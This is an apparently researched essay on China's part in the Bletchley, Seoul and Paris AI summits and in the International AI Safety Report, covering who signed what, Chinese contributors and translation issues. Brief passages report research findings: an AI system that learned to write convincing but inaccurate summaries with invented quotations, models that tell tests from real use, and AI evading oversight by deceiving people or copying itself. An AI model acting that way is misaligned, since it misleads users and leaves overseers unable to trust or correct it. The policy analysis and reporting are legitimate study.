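# China at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and in the International AI Safety Report

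## China and the AI safety summits before Paris, 2023 to January 2025

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks and includes the models behind chatbots. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canada-based computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group of 96 experts who worked on it, several of them from China. Two weeks later, on 10 and 11 February, France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. China and some sixty other governments and bodies signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. At a side event, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they called China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Concordia AI,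 a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign experts, reported these events in Paris in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

By then China had been attending these summits for fifteen months, on terms that the hosts partly set.

### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. It covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A week earlier, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not work together without one. He concluded that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power, which was why Britain had invited China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had already made a more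 self-interested argument, reported by HuffPost UK, that Britain could not keep its own public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology.

Members of Sunak's own Conservative Party objected to China's invitation. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked for it to be withdrawn and, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), stressed the need to work with allies. She also thought it unreasonable to expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, accused the government of a stance that "smells of appeasement", The Independent reported. After the summit agreed its text, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that both the people who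 wanted China kept out and those who thought agreement with China impossible "were wrong".

Truss's complaint about compliance is the harder one to answer, and the summit did not really answer it. A signature does not show that a government will keep its word, and the countries at Bletchley promised very little that was definite enough to check.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening plenary. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*, Wu called for stronger management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more of a voice. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI also attended, so the newsletter is partly a participant's account.

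Concordia AI treats the arrival in Paris of a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, as a significant step up from the vice minister China sent to Bletchley. That is fair, but the vice minister's modest rank may partly reflect the meeting to which China was invited. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting, both at Bletchley and in Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the leaders' session on the second day at Bletchley, where governments and companies agreed to collaborate on testing new models. The participants named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) include neither China nor any Chinese company. India and Brazil are also absent from the list.

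### What China signed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In its central passage, on frontier AI, the signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They warned that people might misuse a model on purpose, or that developers might lose control of a system whose behaviour does not match what humans intend. They attributed these risks partly to the models' capabilities, which are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. Cybersecurity and biotechnology were among the fields that worried them most. They called work on these risks especially urgent because AI was changing fast and unpredictably while investment in it accelerated.

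The undertakings that follow are much softer. The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies", while recognising that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. They gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but set no specific tests, thresholds or dates. They also welcomed policies to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity and promised to work through existing international forums, both of which were close to what China was already asking for. China's signature is therefore good evidence that Beijing would formally accept that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, but almost no evidence of what it would do to prevent that harm.

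Sunak wanted a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, and the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report and supplied the secretariat. A group of academics would summarise existing research without producing any of their own, advised by an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating countries. The report was to make no policy recommendations, which presumably made it easier for governments with very different AI policies to support.

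When the UK government announced the panel, it described the members as nominees of the nations invited to Bletchley, plus representatives of the European Union and the United Nations. China's contested invitation to Bletchley therefore also gave it a place on the panel. The project was later renamed the International AI Safety Report.

### China's own proposal, and the word *anquan*

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering for China's overseas investment programme. This gave Wu a Chinese text to refer to at Bletchley. Concordia AI called it the most comprehensive document China had issued on international AI governance. China later submitted it to a United Nations commission in Chinese and English, as part of the government's *Contribution by China* (2025), so the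 two versions can be compared.

Much of the Initiative is about who gets to develop AI and who gets to make the rules. The Initiative calls for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and for anyone supplying AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving country. China supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, with more say for developing countries, and wants AI technology shared on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but American export controls on advanced chips fit the description well.

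The passages on risk are shorter. China asks for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, for developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and for AI to always stay under human control. It also wants joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised crime. Much of this overlaps with the Bletchley Declaration. But the English text never uses the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", so the declaration China signed at Bletchley was stronger on the severity of the danger than China's own text.

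The Initiative also asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word translated as "security" is *anquan* (安全), which can also mean "safety". The official 2023 translation uses "security" when it says AI should become "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". In the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which China issued in July 2024, the same term in a nearly identical list is translated as "safety". One sentence of the declaration attaches great importance to both "AI safety" and "data security", and the Chinese uses *anquan* for both. The Initiative also makes "ensuring social security" a condition of AI development, but the Chinese phrase refers to keeping society safe, not to welfare benefits such as pensions.

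The word *anquan* also covers things that few people at Bletchley would have called AI safety. In October 2023, the month of the Initiative, a Chinese standards committee published draft *anquan* requirements for generative AI services. Concordia AI counted 31 risks in the draft, in five categories. One category was content that violates "socialist core values", and two others were discrimination and breaches of commercial rules. The draft did not focus on the dangers of frontier models. A Chinese commitment to AI *anquan* may therefore refer to censorship, data protection, keeping control of a powerful system, or all three, and readers can tell which only from the context. The official English still tends to use "security". In August 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published remarks comparing development and security to the two wings of a bird, alongside a call to keep AI "always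 under human control".

### Safety institutes and the Seoul summit

Sunak announced the first AI Safety Institute in his speech a week before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own at the summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defines such institutes broadly as government-backed organisations responsible for reducing AI risks.

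The British and American institutes test AI models. They might examine, for instance, whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyber attack, or whether it has dangerous biological capabilities. They also deal with their counterparts abroad and do research, including on "safety cases", which are developers' structured arguments for why a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe. Sunak argued that a public body was needed because companies were marking their own homework and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also insisted that Britain would not rush to regulate. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) makes fairly clear that the new institute depended on access that companies had agreed to give.

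Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced AI safety institutes by the time of the second summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Singer and colleagues count ten jurisdictions that had launched one by February 2025. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union also agreed that their institutes would cooperate as a network. China had no institute to include in the network, and it did not take part in the leaders' session. The leaders at that session issued the Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They represented the same ten countries that, with the European Union, had taken part in the session on testing at Bletchley, and the European Union was represented again.

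China took part in the ministers' meeting on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the main participants, and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke at the meeting. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the official list of signatories, which contains 27 countries and the European Union but not China. The preamble of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names the same signatories.

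The ministers went further than Bletchley by agreeing to develop shared thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" unless mitigated. Examples included a model that gives real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion at the summit in France.

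The British government did not explain why China's signature was missing from the Seoul statement. It said only that China had attended in person, with officials, academics and companies, and had joined the discussions on safety. Brazil and Ireland also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and are absent from the Seoul list, so China's absence alone is weak evidence that it objected to the thresholds.

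### The Third Plenum and DeepSeek-R1

At the Third Plenum in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the Chinese Communist Party leadership set out its economic and social programme for the next five years. The plenum's decision, one of the party's most authoritative documents, included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues regard this as the party's most prominent endorsement of AI safety up to that point.

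It is less clear what kind of safety the leadership meant, partly because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The goal appears among major public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests large-scale harm, but the official explainer referred to risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, in favour of research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. That is much closer to the language of Bletchley, but it is one provincial official's reading. The leadership still counted AI safety among the risks to monitor in the revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies, as Concordia AI noted.

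None of this committed China to setting up a safety institute. Some Chinese experts hoped for one and took the decision as encouragement. Over the following months, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be seeking the role.

In January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, China's top science and technology official, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a threat that is very likely and widely neglected. Ding also argued that safety and development are compatible, since a driver needs working brakes to go fast. Concordia AI had not previously seen a Chinese leader apply the term "gray rhino" to international AI competition, and noted that its use in finance had tended to coincide with real government action.

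In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run or modify the model. The release shook financial markets around the world. Within weeks, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Xi was pressing for AI to spread rapidly through the economy and for China to rely on its own technology.

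R1, released a few weeks before the Paris summit opened, gave other governments more reason to care about China's views on safety. At Bletchley, they could regard China as a large country that ought to be included. Singer and colleagues argue that after R1, Chinese frontier models were globally competitive, and foreign companies and security analysts needed to understand how China handles dangers ranging from AI help with making pathogens to systems that escape human control.

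## Chinese contributors to the International AI Safety Report

Bengio's team published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. According to the contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), governments and international bodies nominated only 33 of the 96 experts, the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The other 63 were Bengio, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 further writers and 32 senior advisers. Four of the 96 worked at institutions in mainland China, and the Chinese government had nominated one of them. In *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, wrongly described all 96 as nominees of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, which makes China's official role look larger than it was.

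### Who could change the text

The UK government set out the rules a year earlier in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio chose the writers and senior advisers and made the final decisions on scope, content and wording. The panel had to meet at least twice to comment on drafts, and Bengio decided where its members could not agree. Members then saw a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could have their dissent noted in a footnote or appendix.

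So a government's nominee could record an objection but could not delete a sentence. Bengio wrote in the foreword that Britain had agreed that the scientists would have "complete independence". Companies and civil society groups also reviewed the text but had no formal powers under the rules.

| Chinese contributor | Role | Chosen by | What the role allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Expert Advisory Panel | Chinese government | Comment on drafts; have a dissent noted |
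| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Bengio | Advise the writers |
| Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Bengio | Advise the writers |
| Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Writing group | Bengio | Draft text, subject to Bengio's decision |
| Zhipu.ai | Industry reviewer | Not stated | Comment on the text |
| Concordia AI | Thanked by the secretariat | Not stated | Comment on the text |

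Zeng is a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation and has served on China's national committee for AI governance, so he is more a government adviser than an official. China, Germany, India and South Korea nominated researchers, while some other countries nominated officials. The American nominee, for example, worked at the Department of Commerce.

Ng was the most directly involved in writing the text, although the contributor list does not show who wrote which passage. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she manages Concordia AI's dealings with the United Nations and the AI safety summits. Ng, Yao and Zhang had also contributed to Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, the interim edition of May 2024. Another writer, Leila Khalatbari, was from the Hong Kong University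 of Science and Technology.

Zhipu.ai, a Beijing developer of language models, was the only mainland Chinese company among the fourteen industry reviewers. The others included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both attended the Bletchley summit, were not reviewers, and neither was DeepSeek.

### Did China endorse the report?

China is listed as a nominating country, but this does not mean it endorsed the report. According to the disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of Bengio or any individual contributor, "nor any of the governments that have supported its development". No individual finding can therefore be attributed to Zeng or the Chinese government.

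Still, the panel's role went a little beyond neutral review. A UK government notice of July 2025, also titled *International AI Safety Report*, says the panel's duties for the second edition include to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The press release for that edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes the report as "backed by" the panel. China supported the process and nominated someone to advise on it but did not adopt the conclusions, though a reader could easily take these descriptions to mean that governments endorsed the report.

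### What the contributors had already said about extreme risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed it. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted only one other Chinese expert, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, among the first 370 or so signatories.

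Zeng explained his reasons a few days later in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an article published by his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and also by *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. He accepted that a future superintelligence might threaten human survival, but thought researchers could perhaps deal with this if they started now. He worried more about present-day AI, which processes information without understanding what a human being or death is. It could therefore take a lethal action without "realizing" it, and people might not notice in time. It could also deepen hostility between groups of people, or control weapons. Zeng wanted a global AI safety committee that included every country.

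That July, Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI, which Britain convened. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng offered a "personal view", while Ambassador Zhang Jun represented China. Zeng told the council that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction, according to the United Nations summary.

Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had a closer connection to Bengio. In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, the three of them and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhipu's chief executive signed a statement proposing "red lines"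 against building AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The participants presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, were enthusiastic. In Venice that September, Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed another statement, which called AI safety a "global public good".

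In May 2024, between those two meetings, Yao and Zhang published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. Tsinghua University published a Chinese translation.

The Chinese scientists in the report came largely from a circle already worried about extreme risks, and Bengio had worked with several of them before. This does not make them marginal figures in China, but their presence is poor evidence of what Chinese researchers in general think. The list of contributors also has few obvious representatives of Chinese industry.

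The group has continued to meet. In April 2026, Yao and Zhang joined Bengio and Russell in London for the fifth dialogue, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) described in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate a response. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds at which a model would need testing and perhaps a delayed release. They considered this especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Such thresholds would be a substantial demand on Chinese companies that release their best models with open weights.

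### Loss of control

The experts defined loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". They agreed that existing systems could not cause it, but disagreed sharply about how likely it was in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the likelihood was modest but the possible harm was serious enough to deserve attention.

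Most of the discussion is about systems that actively undermine control. A system would need the ability to do this, for example by deceiving its overseers or copying itself, and would have to use that ability. It might do so because someone instructed it to or because its training went wrong. In one experiment, people with too little time judged an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. It was unclear from the evidence at the time whether such problems get easier or harder to fix as systems improve.

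In 2023, Zeng worried mainly about systems that understand too little. That worry does not fit this picture very well and is closer to what the experts called passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them.

Bengio and the other experts also wrote that competition between companies or countries can lead them to accept larger risks. Ding Xuexiang had made a similar point about international competition in Davos that same month. The similarity is limited to competition and doesn't show how likely Chinese leaders think loss of control is.

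### The research divide and DeepSeek-R1

China's diplomats often speak for developing countries that lack access to AI. But the experts wrote in the report that research and development on general-purpose AI takes place mainly in a few Western countries and China, and that much of the world may come to depend on them. American developers produced 56% of the notable models of 2023. The United States and China also lead in training skilled researchers. Researchers in poorer countries often rely on North American and Chinese companies for computing power and open-weight models.

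The main cause is cost. An Nvidia H100, one of the leading AI chips, typically cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of such chips. Training courses, shared computing power and open-source models had not closed the gap. This casts some doubt on China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative that open-source sharing is part of the answer, although the experts acknowledged that such efforts need time and a lot of money.

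Writing ended on 5 December 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 was released, so R1 appears only in a note that Bengio added before publication. The note is mostly about o3, an OpenAI model that had done far better than its predecessors on hard tests of reasoning and programming. Part of the gain came from doing more computation on each problem, which makes the model more expensive to use. Bengio cited R1 as a sign that researchers were bringing such costs down, but he did not assess its safety.

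### The Chinese summary and the reception in China

The UK government published the report's official Chinese-language summary, *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues. The summary includes the note on R1 and the passage on the research divide, but leaves out the 56% figure, which comes from the full chapter.

The translation is close, but a few differences matter here. The translators rendered "loss of control" as *shikong* (失控), an ordinary word for something that has got out of hand. In describing experts' views on whether this will happen, they changed "implausible" to "not very likely" and "likely" to "possible" (有可能), which makes the disagreement look milder than it was. In the disclaimer, "governments" became "government personnel". These are probably slips, and nothing suggests that Beijing influenced them. In translating Bengio's phrase "safety and security implications",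 the translators kept *anquan* for safety and used a second word, *anbao* (安保), for security.

There is little evidence of how people in China received the report. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, commented on it in Paris. When the second edition came out, Fudan University in Shanghai published a short notice, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), in which Liu and Yuan asked whether the world had become safer since the first edition. The notice mentioned Bengio and the participating countries, but none of the Chinese contributors.

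### The 2026 edition and the American absence

The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the next summit, in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again list Yao and Zhang as senior advisers and Ng as a writer. Zeng was China's nominee to the panel in the UK government's July 2025 list. Scott Singer, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of China's AI safety institute, joined the writing group.

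Zhipu was no longer a reviewer. The eighteen industry reviewers now included OpenAI and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, but no Chinese company. The list does not show whether Chinese companies declined or were not invited. The report lost its only direct contact with Chinese developers as their models were becoming more important.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the subject matter to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. They kept the chapter on loss of control and reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. They dropped the separate chapter on the research divide, probably the part closest to what China says in international meetings.

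China remained among the countries that nominated panel members. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating countries, the same as the previous year's 30 except for the United States. The United States still had a nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, in July 2025.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the final report, though he said it had given feedback on earlier versions. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for an explanation, so it is unclear whether the United States objected to the text or was withdrawing from another international project. It had declined to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Bengio regretted the decision, although the report does not depend on American support.

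In January 2025, every country on the panel had a nominee more or less by default, because the seats came with the Bletchley invitations. A year later, the American withdrawal had shown that a government could leave, but China had stayed. That is some evidence that Beijing wanted to remain part of the process, though the panel gave "technical feedback only" and staying required very little of China. American companies and universities continued to review and write much of the report without their government.

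## The Paris statement: what China signed and why the US and UK did not

China's nominee could advise on the International AI Safety Report without committing Beijing to any of it, but the Chinese government itself signed the Paris statement. The statement is not binding, and its six numbered paragraphs contain far more about access to AI and economic development than about the dangers Bengio's experts had described two weeks earlier.

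### What the signatories agreed

The French presidency released the English text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on the summit's last day. In the first paragraph, the signatories promise to narrow digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They favour "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The meaning is clearer in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), where the models are to respect *national* frameworks. China could therefore endorse the kind of open-weight release that had just made DeepSeek famous without loosening any of its controls on AI services.

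In the statement's second paragraph, the signatories call for AI that is "human rights based", puts people first and deserves their trust. They also stress the urgent need to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, a theme China regularly raises.

The third paragraph contains the six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
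- innovation without excessive market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance

The statement then lists three projects. The first is a platform for AI in the public interest, whose nine founding countries include France, India, Kenya and Germany but not China. The others are an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and work. These projects are the most concrete part of the statement, and none deals with dangerous models.

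In the fourth paragraph, the participants reaffirm their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, both under the United Nations. China had wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance since at least its 2023 Initiative. The participants also call for global reflection on many subjects, including safety, human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

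The fifth paragraph, which is three sentences long, covers safety. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety, commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. Then, in the statement's only use of the word "risks", they promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", roughly the danger of false or misleading content, and to continue work on transparency.

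The statement's last paragraph lists the next "milestones", including the 2025 World AI Conference, a Chinese government event held in Shanghai. Some sixty governments and organisations thereby endorsed the event.

A footnote limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The footnote is missing from the copy the Prime Minister of Canada published, so someone who read only that copy could think the statement also covered military AI.

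Diplomats had settled nearly all of the statement's wording before anyone spoke in Paris. The draft dated 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), already has the footnote and the mention of the Shanghai conference. EU governments had endorsed the statement the previous evening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The main later change was in the fourth paragraph, where the draft said participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" and the final version says only that they take note of discussions in international forums. The draft does not show who asked for the change.

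### What was left out

At Bletchley, China had agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and that developers might lose control of it. The Paris statement mentions neither risk. It also does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, or give developers of the most capable models any special responsibility to test them. Ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready for discussion in France, but the statement has no thresholds and no plan to set any. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although many of the governments that signed the statement had nominated people to the report's panel.

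Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that the statement builds on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It does in that the signatories praised both summits and withdrew nothing. China's acceptance at Bletchley that AI could pose catastrophic risks still stood after Paris, but China had not renewed it or added to it.

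### How many countries signed?

Published counts of signatories range from "more than 30" to about 64. The Canadian copy of the statement lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, and the Élysée's French text lists the same 60 names. Nearly half of the countries are the 27 EU members, which had approved the text together as a bloc.

The Élysée's English release, apparently the earlier of the two, has 73 entries, with Estonia listed twice and Cambodia missing. Fifteen of the entries are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the French university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Most of these are not on the French list, perhaps because the Élysée decided to count only governments and the two unions.

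Some countries probably signed late. Reuters reported that the Élysée said on the day that more might still sign. By 12 February, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) had attributed a count of 61 countries to the Élysée. Iceland's copy of the statement lists 61 countries and two organisations, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories.

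Press reports added to the confusion over the number of signatories. The Law Gazette reported 60 national governments as well as the EU and the African Union, apparently counting the two unions twice. The figure of "more than 30" comes from Chinese state media, which seem to have mistaken the number of countries represented by leaders or senior officials for the number of signatories. All three of the Canadian and French lists include China and omit the United States and the United Kingdom.

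### Zhang Guoqing's speech and the foreign ministry

Zhang went to Paris as Xi's special representative. He was a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) that he was travelling at the host's invitation.

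Chinese state media published summaries of Zhang's speech on 10 February. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he offered to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI. He presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as China's contribution and called for AI "for good", more cooperation on innovation, wider benefits and better global governance. He also invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) also mentions an invitation to the World AI Conference. Zhang does not name a specific danger from AI in either account.

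Ding Xuexiang had been more direct in Davos three weeks earlier. He made his remarks about brakes and the "gray rhino" of unchecked competition while answering a question after his speech, according to *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025). He also said China would not "engage in excessive international competition". He wanted "strong and effective rules" under the United Nations, and thought the UN could draw on its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity.

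Both men supported international governance and wider access to AI, but only Ding is on record as warning that competition itself could be dangerous. He did not call for a slowdown, and he expressed confidence that China's existing regulation was robust. Zhang may have said more about risk than the state media chose to report.

On the day of his speech, Zhang also met President Emmanuel Macron and discussed the next sixty years of relations between China and France. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and, according to Xinhua, reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", which usually means not simply following Washington.

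On 12 February, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China's signature showed its "positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). He also said at the press conference that the summit had praised China's work on a UN resolution about AI capacity-building. The Paris statement does not support this, because its signatories acknowledge "United Nations General Assembly Resolutions" in general and do not single out China's. Guo was right that they had listed the Shanghai conference as a milestone.

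A reporter then asked Guo about the American refusal and about US Vice President JD Vance, who had attacked "authoritarian regimes" in his speech. Guo replied that China took AI safety and security seriously and opposed drawing ideological lines or "overstretching the concept of national security". He had given much the same answer about DeepSeek on 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, as CGTN's *China stands ready to enhance exchange and cooperation on AI* (2025) reported. It was a stock reply, so it tells us little about how Beijing saw the American decision.

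### Why the United States refused

The US government did not immediately explain why it had not signed. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that the US had questioned the statement's wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". The best evidence of its reasons is Vance's speech on 11 February, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

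Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also wanted AI to be free from ideological bias and to help workers rather than replace them. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. He suspected that large companies asking for safety rules might be trying to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He aimed much of his criticism at Europe, particularly the EU's rules on online content and data protection.

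Vance then said that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance and to produce propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and told the other governments in the room that buying cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* noted that he did not mention China or DeepSeek, but his examples included 5G equipment, and few listeners can have doubted that he meant China.

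The new American administration's dislike of international regulation and of words such as "inclusive" is enough to explain why the United States refused to sign. I doubt that China's signing was the main reason, since the previous administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

### Why Britain refused

The British government's explanation was almost the opposite of the American one. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the government "agreed with much" of the statement but found too little practical clarity on global governance. It also thought the signatories had not properly addressed "harder questions around national security". Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration.

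The government repeated this explanation in July 2025, when a minister answered a question from a member of the House of Lords in nearly the same words (Twycross, 2025). The minister did not say which passages the government objected to or what it had wanted instead. The statement's limit to civil uses may have been part of the problem. But criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens also threaten national security, and the signatories could have addressed that threat without discussing military AI.

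Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, questioned the official reasons for Britain's refusal to sign, finding it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought Britain was risking its credibility on safe and ethical AI.

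### Empty or usefully broad?

The British complaint about vagueness was fair, though Britain may have had other reasons for refusing to sign. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to give more attention to AI's security risks.

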